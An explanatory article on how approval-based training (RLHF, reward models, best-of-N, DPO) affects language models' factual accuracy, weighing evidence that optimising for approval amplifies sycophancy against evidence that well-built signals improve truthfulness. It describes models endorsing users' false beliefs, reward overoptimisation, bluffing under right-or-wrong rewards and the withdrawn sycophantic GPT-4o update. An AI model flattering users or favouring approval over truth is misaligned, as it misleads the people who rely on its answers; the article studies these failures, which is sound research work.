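# Training language models on approval feedback and what it does to their factual accuracy

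## How approval becomes a training signal

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that its developer adjusted after initial training, partly with approval signals. An approval signal is any measure of whether a person liked an answer, such as a thumbs-up, a vote between two answers, or a choice to continue the conversation. These signals are easy to collect and capture qualities that nobody knows how to write as rules, but they do not directly measure whether an answer is true.

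Suppose a user with a cold tells a chatbot that antibiotics will clear it up, and asks how many days to keep taking some pills left over from last year. The model could reply that it is smart to act early and that five to seven days is usual. Or it could reply that colds are caused by viruses, which antibiotics don't affect, and that the pills may bring side effects for no benefit. Users are likely to give the first reply more thumbs-ups, though some would be grateful for the correction. The first reply answers the question and confirms what the user already thought, and a user who believes in the pills has no way of spotting the error before clicking. The cold will probably be gone in a week either way, and the user may well credit the pills.

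### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, compares a pretrained Llama model from Meta with Tülu 3, a model that had also gone through the later stages of training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the Llama model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about state governors, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Both models had the fact, but the later stages changed how the model used it.

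The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer continues the next-word training on those answers. The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this step in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A model trained this way answers questions in the right format, but because it has only seen answers to imitate, it hasn't learned which of two passable answers people would prefer.

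Developers collect data on approval by asking people to compare answers. Judging answers is often easier than writing them, which is much of the method's appeal. Contractors for Ouyang and colleagues ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The developer then uses the pairs to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number predicting how much people would approve of the answer.

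In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to answers, and the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage for 256,000 rounds without using human labels for any of those answers. The reward model replaces the annotators at this stage and reproduces whatever errors it learned from them.

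RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes a newer method used alongside it, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores answers in fields such as mathematics where software can check them. Developers also combine several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The weight given to each signal affects the result, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training for a GPT-4o update and withdrew the update within days.

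### Turning choices into a number

Most reward models rest on a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. With rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, the chance that A wins is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 101 and 100 also give 73%.

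Training uses the formula in reverse, estimating the rewards from the known choices. For each pair, the reward model's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. If it scores A at 1 and B at 0, the penalty is about 0.31 when the annotator picked A and 1.31 when the annotator picked B. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty. If 73% of annotators prefer A, the average is lowest when A scores one point higher than B. The best gap shrinks to about 0.4 if 60% prefer A.

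So the reward gap reflects how many people preferred an answer, but not their reasons. A vote for a kind tone is recorded the same way as a vote for a correct dosage. Annotators also disagree with one another. The InstructGPT annotators agreed only about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by annotators outside their training data.

### How hard to push

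A reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble those it learned from. A policy that chases its score without limit can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers charge the policy for moving away from where it started. In words, the objective is to earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty for departing from the original model. In symbols, and in the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

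$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, r the reward, π the policy and π_ref the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are the same. β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from π_ref.

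This objective has an exact solution. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the original model gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80% of the time, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The ideal policy gives A about 40% of the time with β at 1, 65% with β at 0.5, and 93% with β at 0.25. People's preferences are the same in all three cases, but lowering β increases the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training pushes the policy towards high-reward answers. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

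(Readers who move between papers should watch the symbol. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, divide the penalty by β where most papers multiply, so in their work a larger β means more pressure.)

A developer can also steer a model's output toward approval without retraining the model. In best-of-N, the model drafts N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. If the model gives answer A in 20% of drafts and answer B in the rest, and the reward model always scores A higher, best-of-4 returns A 59% of the time and best-of-16 returns it 97% of the time. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly used 16 drafts when they collected comparisons this way at Anthropic. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement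 Learning from User Feedback*, drew four drafts and trained the policy on the winner.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution above can be reversed to calculate, from a policy and its starting point, the reward for which that policy would be ideal. That reward equals β times the logarithm of π/π_ref, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The penalty can therefore be written entirely in terms of the policy. Training on it raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest changes for the pairs that the policy misorders most badly.

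Direct preference optimization (DPO) is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute, and many openly published models have been trained with it. It still relies on people's comparisons of answers, so if those people tended to prefer agreeable answers, the policy learns that preference directly.

### Whose approval

Human feedback can come from a product's users, who give feedback on their own conversations, or from annotators, whom a developer hires and instructs to compare or grade answers. Evidence about one group does not necessarily apply to the other.

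Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million answers from Meta's assistant, each labelled 1 if the user had given it a heart and 0 if not. A missing heart therefore counted against an answer, whatever the reason for it. Users give a heart by pressing and holding on an answer and selecting it. They did so for about 0.1% of messages, without any guidelines on what a heart should mean. Hearts clustered in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation on a friendly note.

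Users know what they wanted from a conversation, which annotators usually don't. But users are often poorly placed to judge whether an answer is true, because they tend not to know the answers to the questions they ask and tend to believe any false claims they make. They do notice when code fails to run or an answer misses the point. OpenAI regards a thumbs-down as a usually reliable sign that something went wrong, but also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

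Approval ratings depend heavily on the instructions annotators receive. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors graded each answer from 1 to 7 and flagged specific faults before ranking the set, which takes much longer than clicking a like button. While they labelled the training data, their instructions were to put helpfulness first. The guidelines for the final evaluations changed the priorities, generally putting truthfulness ahead of helpfulness and asking for answers that were accurate and did not mislead. For instance, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise and not call the matter unclear.

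Paid annotators do not necessarily know the relevant facts either. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that led nowhere. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment in which crowdworkers compared answers about 266 common misconceptions, with minimal instructions that barred them from checking outside sources. The experiment is a sensible test of what unaided readers prefer, but it is weaker evidence about annotators who have time, sources and a reason to look things up.

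The difference between annotators and users can also be unclear. The workers at Anthropic wrote their own messages to the model and chose between its replies, much as a user might. The InstructGPT annotators mostly judged answers to other people's prompts and had to guess what those people meant.

### Accuracy, calibration, sycophancy and likeability

Arguments about approval training easily run together several properties of an answer. Factual accuracy is whether its claims are true, checked against evidence that does not depend on the reader's opinion. Likeability is how much people approve of it, true or not. All four combinations are possible, as these replies to the user with the cold show:

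| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "That sounds miserable. Antibiotics won't help, because a virus causes colds, but rest and plenty to drink should make the week easier." | "Good thinking, getting on top of it early! Five to seven days should do it." |
| Curt | "Antibiotics do not treat colds." | "Seven days. Take them with food." |

A reply's length, formatting and air of expertise may make it likeable, as warmth does. In a milder example from Lambert, a user is panicking about a presentation. A blunt reply and a sympathetic one both recommend some practice and some rest, and differ mainly in tone. The definitions don't rule out reliably producing warm, true replies without also producing more warm, false ones, but whether training can do this in practice is an empirical question.

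Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Shapira and colleagues measure its factual form by calculating how often a model endorses a user's false belief. The user may state the belief outright or only imply it, as in "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" The measure excludes mistakes the model would make anyway. For example, mistakenly recommending antibiotics is sycophantic if the model does so only for users who already believe in them, but reflects ignorance if it also does so for users with no opinion. Some researchers also use the word for excessive praise or emotional validation where no fact is at stake.

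A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. An accurate answer can still be badly calibrated, for example when the model states a lucky guess as settled fact.

A reward model can be well calibrated about approval, which is easy to mistake for calibration about facts. Bai and colleagues found that the scores of a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons predicted very well how often crowdworkers would prefer one answer to another. Yet their reward models also strongly preferred a polished account of US presidential elections that got the number of electors wrong to a plain admission of not knowing. People wrote that example by hand, and it probably differed from the machine-written answers in the training data, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. It does show that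 a score can predict approval well in general and still strongly favor a false answer.

### The dispute

One view is that people reward agreement and polish even when the content is wrong, so the harder a developer optimises for approval, the more the model will put pleasing people ahead of being truthful. The other is that people mostly prefer true answers when they can recognise them, so approval training makes models more accurate if the signal is well built, and the known failures come from badly built signals.

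Both sides can accept that people sometimes choose a pleasing falsehood over a plain correction. Much of their disagreement is about how often this happens and how much instructions, time and sources reduce it. They also disagree about whether training magnifies a small bias in the votes or lets other signals outweigh it, and whether a model can learn a likeable manner without also learning a habit of agreeing. One side sees the record of real products as evidence against approval signals in general, while the other sees it as evidence against a few badly weighted ones. Finally, they disagree about whether fact-checked rewards and better testing before release are enough, or whether developers should give approval much less influence over training.

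## The view that optimising for approval trades truth for agreement

People who take this view claim that when a user holds a false belief, answers that endorse it often score higher than answers that correct it, and training then makes endorsement more common. They need not think that users usually prefer falsehoods. The underlying worry is much older than chatbots, but Shapira and colleagues make the most careful case for this claim, because they separate the bias that annotators put into the reward from the amplification that optimisation adds, and prove how one leads to the other.

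### Goodhart's law and over-optimised rewards

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." and it plausibly applies to approval. Before a model is trained on approval, the answers people prefer may well be more accurate on average. Training on approval then also favours answers that people like for reasons other than accuracy.

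Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they had a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimised a policy against the smaller models. As the policy's score on a small reward model climbed, its gold score rose for a while and then fell. For best-of-N, a simple formula fitted the gold score:

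$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. The researchers chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

Simple random error in the reward model isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. Then each extra point of the reward model's score brings half a point of gold on average, so the gold score rises more slowly but never drops. The fall must come from a different kind of noise or from something other than noise. Gao and colleagues expect most of it to come from answers unlike any in the reward model's training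 data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length in answers that are already far too long.

Dropping the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the kind of curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score.

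Adding comparisons increases the gain in gold reward, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the best attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence from the starting model that the developer allows. Ignoring constants, a developer with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion to double the gain. The dependence on M held in tests with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, for both best-of-N and an idealised version of reinforcement learning.

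In all the experiments with a gold reward model, that model's scores are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that this leaves out a second source of error, because human labellers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want. More data makes a reward model match its labellers more closely, including their mistakes. To study this problem alone, Shapira and colleagues assume the reward model has unlimited data and ask what happens when it has learned people's approval perfectly.

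### How pressure multiplies agreement

Their argument starts from the exact solution to the training objective, which in their notation (where a larger β means more pressure) is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

The base policy, π_base, is the model before approval training, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over its answers. The ideal policy changes only how often each answer comes up, so it adds no answer that the base policy couldn't have given.

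In the earlier example, a user thinks antibiotics cure colds, and the model gets a reward of 1 for endorsing this belief and 0 for correcting it. Suppose the base model endorses the belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. At β = 1, each endorsement gets a weight of e, about 2.72, and each correction gets a weight of 1. Endorsements then make up 0.54 of a total weight of 1.34, or about 40% of answers.

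Theorem 1 of the paper extends this to any reward and any measurable feature of an answer. The feature, g, could be agreement with the user, length or the number of exclamation marks:

$$\text{change in the average of } g \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{base}}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to have larger weights. In the example it is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72, or about 0.275. Dividing by 1.34 gives 0.205, which is the rise from 20% to 40%.

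This theorem is not specific to sycophancy. If correct answers earn higher rewards, the same formula implies that training makes the model more accurate, so supporters of approval training can accept the whole proof. The disagreement is about the sign of the covariance in practice.

The factor 0.2 × 0.8 in the calculation measures how much the base model's answers vary between endorsing and correcting the belief. A model that initially endorses the belief only 1% of the time would do so only 2.7% of the time at β = 1. Firm knowledge therefore limits the change, and the largest changes should come on questions where the base model's answers were already split. At β = 5, however, the same rewards would make the model that started at 1% endorse the belief 60% of the time.

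Under weak pressure, when β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the condition simplifies to one on the covariance between agreement and the reward itself. For a single prompt, this covariance has the same sign as the reward tilt, which is the average reward for answers that endorse the false belief minus the average for answers that correct it. If the covariance is positive on average across prompts, a small enough amount of optimisation must increase sycophancy, which is the idea behind Theorem 2. In the example at β = 0.1, the approximation gives a rise of 1.6 percentage points and the exact formula gives 1.65. The result is useful because a researcher can measure a reward model's tilt without training a policy on it.

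The average can be misleading under strong pressure because the exponential gives enormous weight to the few answers with the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which mild pressure increases agreement and strong pressure reduces it. The table gives numerical examples of this case and the reverse case, both starting from a model that agrees 20% of the time.

| Rewards | Agreement at β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
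|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing answers earn 1, corrections earn 0 | 29% | 40% | 65% |
| The same, but one correction in 100 earns 5 | 27% | 22% | 1% |
| Corrections earn 1, agreeing answers earn 0, but one agreeing answer in 100 earns 5 | 14% | 19% | 88% |

In the middle row, a few outstanding corrections come to dominate the output as pressure grows, so more pressure fixes the problem. The bottom row is more worrying. Its tilt is towards the truth, so a developer who trained gently would see sycophancy fall, but at β = 2 a handful of very appealing falsehoods make up most of the output. More pressure therefore doesn't always mean more agreement. It favours the responses with the highest rewards, which may not be the kind that scores best on average.

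All of these figures rest on the assumption of exact optimisation, which real training only approximates. Best-of-N doesn't need that assumption, because the selection happens exactly as described. If an answer scores higher than a fraction u of the base model's answers, it beats N − 1 other drafts with probability u^(N−1). With four drafts, an answer at the 99th percentile wins 97% of the time and an answer at the median wins 12.5% of the time. The change in any feature equals N times its covariance with u^(N−1) (Theorem 3).

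In the example, best-of-4 raises agreement from 20% to 59%, because the chance that all four drafts correct the user is only 0.8⁴, or 41%. The model that starts at 1% agreement rises to about 4% with four drafts and 15% with sixteen. Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, so the effect is the same whether endorsements always score slightly above corrections or far above them.

### From votes to tilt

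Shapira and colleagues trace a reward model's tilt to mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each mixed pair, they convert the share of annotators who would prefer the endorsement to log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), then average across pairs. In Theorem 4, they prove that if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, the tilt is positive exactly when this average is positive. Their proof also shows that the two are equal. A tilt of 1, as in the example, corresponds to 73% of annotators preferring the endorsement, and a 60% preference gives a tilt of about 0.4.

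Together, the two halves of the argument imply that if every mixed pair splits the annotators in the same way, training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by the annotators' odds of preferring an endorsement, raised to the power β. If 60% of annotators prefer endorsements, their odds are 1.5 to 1. A model that starts at 20% agreement then reaches 27% at β = 1, 36% at β = 2 and 65% at β = 5. A modest preference among annotators can therefore become the model's usual behaviour. If 60% of annotators instead prefer corrections, agreement falls by the same rule from 20% to 14% at β = 1 and to 3% at β = 5.

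However, the share of votes that endorsements win doesn't fully determine whether optimisation raises or lowers agreement. Suppose that 90% of endorsing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth are so badly written that they win only 1% of the time. Endorsements win 54% of mixed comparisons overall, yet their average log-odds are slightly negative, because a near-certain loss counts for much more than a narrow win. Very weak pressure would reduce agreement a little, but by β = 1 the badly written answers have dropped out and agreement has risen to about 25%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a reward model can penalise agreement on average however often annotators vote for it, as long as they don't always do so.

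Theorem 5 covers choices that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, for example because people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It guarantees that

$$\text{tilt} \;\ge\; \text{bias} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where the bias is the average log-odds on mixed pairs, ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities on those pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, a 60% preference for endorsements still guarantees a tilt of at least 0.18. With an average error of 5 points the guarantee disappears, though the tilt may still be there. Since real reward models mispredict many individual choices, the theorem is better read as showing that the result survives small errors than as a promise about any particular system.

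The theory also treats each prompt separately, with its own votes, rewards and solution. Under that assumption, optimisation can amplify a bias but never create one, so any bias must come from the reward. But a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so habits can spread from one kind of prompt to another. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to an exam question when the user objects. It traces some of this behaviour to which "teacher" model generated the preference data, even though the data were neutral. If this is right, a developer could balance every mixed pair and still end up with a more sycophantic model.

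Feedback from a model can also reward sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues say their analysis supports feedback from written rules or other models, which might avoid annotators' biases. But *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Google's Gemma model, which had a written constitution to guide its choices. Although the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, the reward model gave it a positive weight.

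### How often reward models favour agreement

The theorems don't establish how common a positive tilt is. To find out, Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which the user either adds a mistaken guess to a factual question or challenges the model's first answer and asks if it is sure. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively suggests that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models then scored all 128 answers. These models had between about 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters and were all trained on human comparisons.

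On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested one. The reward models therefore gave corrections higher scores on most prompts. This is weaker support for the view than its supporters might like, but accuracy on some questions doesn't make up for errors on others. If a model becomes more truthful about muscle and less truthful about antibiotics, a user asking about a cold is still worse off.

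The 30 to 40% figure is best treated as rough. The agreeing answers were written under an instruction not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, so they may have sounded more confident or encouraging than the corrections. Shapira and colleagues point out that some of the tilt may reflect a preference for that style, and they did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts also do not clearly involve a false belief. In one, the user suggests blue as the answer to "What is your favorite color?"

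A second experiment tested whether the tilt predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. The researchers divided the prompts by whether their tilt was positive or negative, had a different language model draft answers without any instruction to agree or correct, and let the reward model pick the best of N. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the positive-tilt prompts and fell on the negative-tilt ones, as the theory predicts. The test was fairly easy to pass, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to choose the answers. The result is still evidence that a tilt measured on artificial answers carries over to answers that another model writes naturally.

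They also compared that second model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, which was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This matches the theory's account of training, but the comparison covers only one pair of ready-made open-source models and can't show that reward tilt caused the increase.

The three reward models are small and some way behind the best public ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested newer ones, including the leader of a standard ranking. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The four newer reward models favoured the wrong answer 24% to 58% of the time, and an older one 63%. Each model had scored the right answer highest without the suggestion, so an inability to identify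 it can't explain the result. This is therefore cleaner evidence of a bias towards agreement than the answers written to order, though it covers only questions with a checkable answer.

The bias varies widely between reward models. Three of the newer ones shared a training pipeline but were built on different language models, and their rates were 24%, 31% and 43%. Another, from the Allen Institute for AI, favoured agreement with users 99.6% of the time when they were right and 58% of the time when they were wrong. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias by deleting the direction in the reward model's internal activations that best tracked agreement. This had worked for biases about length and expressions of uncertainty, but for sycophancy they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or accepting some other drawback. The penalty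 on agreement that Shapira and colleagues propose avoids this trade-off by applying only where the user is mistaken, but a person or system must first recognise the mistake.

### People who judge answers to their own questions

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that answers matching a user's views are more likely to win comparisons. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons annotators might vote this way. An annotator may find agreement kinder or more supportive, even while knowing that the user is wrong. Or the annotator may share the user's false belief and vote for the answer that looks correct.

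The second explanation leads to the author-coupling conjecture, that reward models trained on votes from the people who wrote the prompts will be more sycophantic than those trained on votes from independent annotators, and so will the policies trained on them. The reasoning is that someone who writes a prompt expressing a false belief usually holds that belief, whereas an independent annotator is no more likely than anyone else to hold it. Using independent annotators should therefore help most with private errors, such as a misremembered date, and much less with popular myths, which the annotators may well believe too.

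If the conjecture is right, feedback from product users would have a stronger tilt than feedback from hired annotators, because users who click a thumbs-up are almost always judging answers to their own prompts, while annotators judge answers to other people's. Shapira and colleagues did not test this.

The closest evidence comes from Meta. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) compares three sets of human votes. The votes in Chatbot Arena come from a public site where users choose between answers from two models. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers took the part of the user. Community Alignment drew on annotators in five countries and was designed to capture a diversity of values. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the claims in the prompt. Many pairs tied. Among the rest, the answer that agreed more with the prompt won about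 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and 52% in Community Alignment.

The 59% preference is close to the 60% in the worked example above, but it covers both true and false claims. False claims are the better test, because agreeing with a true claim is not a mistake. On false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the preferred answer in Chatbot Arena was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 23 percentage points. The margin was 3 points in HH-RLHF, while in Community Alignment the less agreeable answer was preferred more often, by 2 points.

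The large margin among real users is what we would expect if the conjecture were true. But the datasets also differ in their instructions, prompts and voters, and any of these differences could produce the gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that how a protocol frames the task may affect people's judgments. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers would have to show the same pairs of answers to the people who asked the questions and to strangers, under the same instructions.

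## The view that feedback improves accuracy when the signal is well built

Supporters of this view argue that approval carries information about correctness. Readers spot many errors and mark answers down for them, so a model that learns from their judgements should make fewer. Supporters accept that some products became sycophantic, but they blame signals that developers chose or weighted badly, or collected from people who couldn't have known the truth. OpenAI holds a version of this view, expecting better and more comprehensive reward signals to produce better models while admitting that each signal "has its quirks".

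### The amplification theorem in reverse

The proof that optimisation can amplify sycophancy also shows that optimisation can reduce it. In the earlier example of the user with a cold, suppose the model endorses antibiotics in 20% of its drafts but the reward model always scores corrections higher. Best-of-4 then returns an endorsement only when all four drafts contain one, which happens on average once in 625 attempts. Corrections earned the higher average score on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested.

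Developers also add rewards together, so a bias in one signal needn't decide the total. If 60% of annotators prefer endorsements, the reward tilts towards endorsements by about 0.4. Adding a bonus of w points for every accurate answer changes the tilt to 0.4 − w, so training favours accurate answers when w is above 0.4. With a bonus of 1 and β at 2 (where a larger β means more pressure), a model that starts at 20% agreement falls to 7%, whereas the votes alone would have raised it to 36%.

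The same arithmetic shows how adding data can spoil a good mixture. If the developer now adds thumbs-up data with a tilt of 0.8, the total becomes 0.4 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.2, and training favours agreement again even though the accuracy bonus is still there. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its failed GPT-4o update of April 2025, saying that a set of changes had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

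All of this depends on the developer having a signal that distinguishes accurate answers from inaccurate ones. Supporters look for it in feedback from instructed annotators, users' complaints and automatic checks.

### What annotators do when told

There is some evidence that instructions to annotators affect how the finished model behaves. OpenAI told the InstructGPT annotators to reward epistemic humility, meaning candour about uncertainty, and the model seems to have become too cautious. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and only later mentioned that the cannonball might obliterate the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instruction was partly responsible. This failure still supports the case for designing the signal carefully, because annotators who rewarded only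 confidence would have pushed the model the other way.

The guidelines for InstructGPT's final evaluations told annotators to put truth first, but to prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful and the stakes were low. They listed medical advice as high-stakes, so annotators should still prefer an answer that corrects a mistake about antibiotics. But annotators put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, so InstructGPT's results don't show what training on truth-first labels would do.

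The annotators also had limited means of checking. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, and it generally told contractors to skip items that needed expertise they lacked. Skipping avoids uninformed labels, but it presumably leaves the reward model with the least data on the questions that most need expertise. A developer could pay for specialists, second opinions and time to look things up. The InstructGPT data can't show whether this would remove a preference for agreement or only reduce honest mistakes.

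### Errors that users notice

User complaints can be reliable evidence that particular answers are wrong and still miss most errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and users flag 10 of the wrong answers and 2 of the right ones. A flagged answer is then wrong 83% of the time, but 90 wrong answers go unflagged. Training on the flags would help. Treating silence as approval would reward the 90 unflagged errors, including those users are pleased to hear, such as a false assurance that their old pills will work.

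According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company collected ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as not factual, then gathered additional labelled comparisons to train its reward models. The flags identify where the model fails, and the comparisons train the reward model to recognise the better answer, so the method doesn't rely on users' judgement alone. This is a much narrower use of feedback than adding every thumbs-up to the reward, although it still misses any error that users don't recognise.

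### Answers that a program can check

When software can check an answer, the reward doesn't need to depend on anyone's approval. *CARE-RFT* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems and gave an answer 1 if it matched the known solution and −1 if it didn't. A model that agrees with a user's wrong sum gets −1, even if its answer is polite. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward of this kind favours wrong answers only if somebody has specified it badly, whereas a reward learned from votes may favour agreement because the voters do.

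However, a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing. If the reward is 1 for a response that matches the solution and −1 for any other response, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.8, while admitting to not knowing gets −1. A developer who used this reward for factual questions could end up with a model that constantly bluffs, even though the reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

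Proper scoring rules avoid this problem by rewarding honest confidence. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event probability q scores log q if it happens and log(1 − q) if it doesn't. If the true chance is p, the expected score is

$$p\,\log q + (1-p)\,\log(1-q)$$

which is highest when q equals p. Someone who is right 70% of the time expects about −0.61 for stating 70% confidence and −1.39 for stating 99%.

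*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) describes reinforcement learning with a reward of this type. The model wrote passages that stated its confidence, and its reward depended on how well those passages supported forecasts of the answers to questions. Training improved calibration, with comparable or better accuracy. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, was about as well calibrated as GPT-4 methods that were far more factual. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to damage calibration, and the damage seen elsewhere must depend at least partly on the reward.

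### InstructGPT and GPT-4

The best-known evidence that approval training improves accuracy comes from InstructGPT (2022) and GPT-4 (2023). Both models are far behind current ones, and their error rates don't indicate how accurate today's products are. They are still worth studying because OpenAI published comparisons from before and after training.

InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3, in 21% of answers against 41%. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a passage, where the answer should contain nothing that isn't in the input. They were measuring faithfulness to a text, which is easier for annotators to judge than truth about the world.

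The InstructGPT paper uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, to test whether the models' claims about the world are true. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, though the detailed results describe the improvements as small but significant. One 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, the InstructGPT models tended to avoid answering, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood.

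The fall in made-up information from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT may not be due only to approval feedback. InstructGPT had been through supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, and GPT-3 had been through neither. In the same evaluation, the model that had only had supervised fine-tuning did better than the finished InstructGPT. The fall is therefore evidence that the training process as a whole helped, but the approval stage seems to have undone some of the gain.

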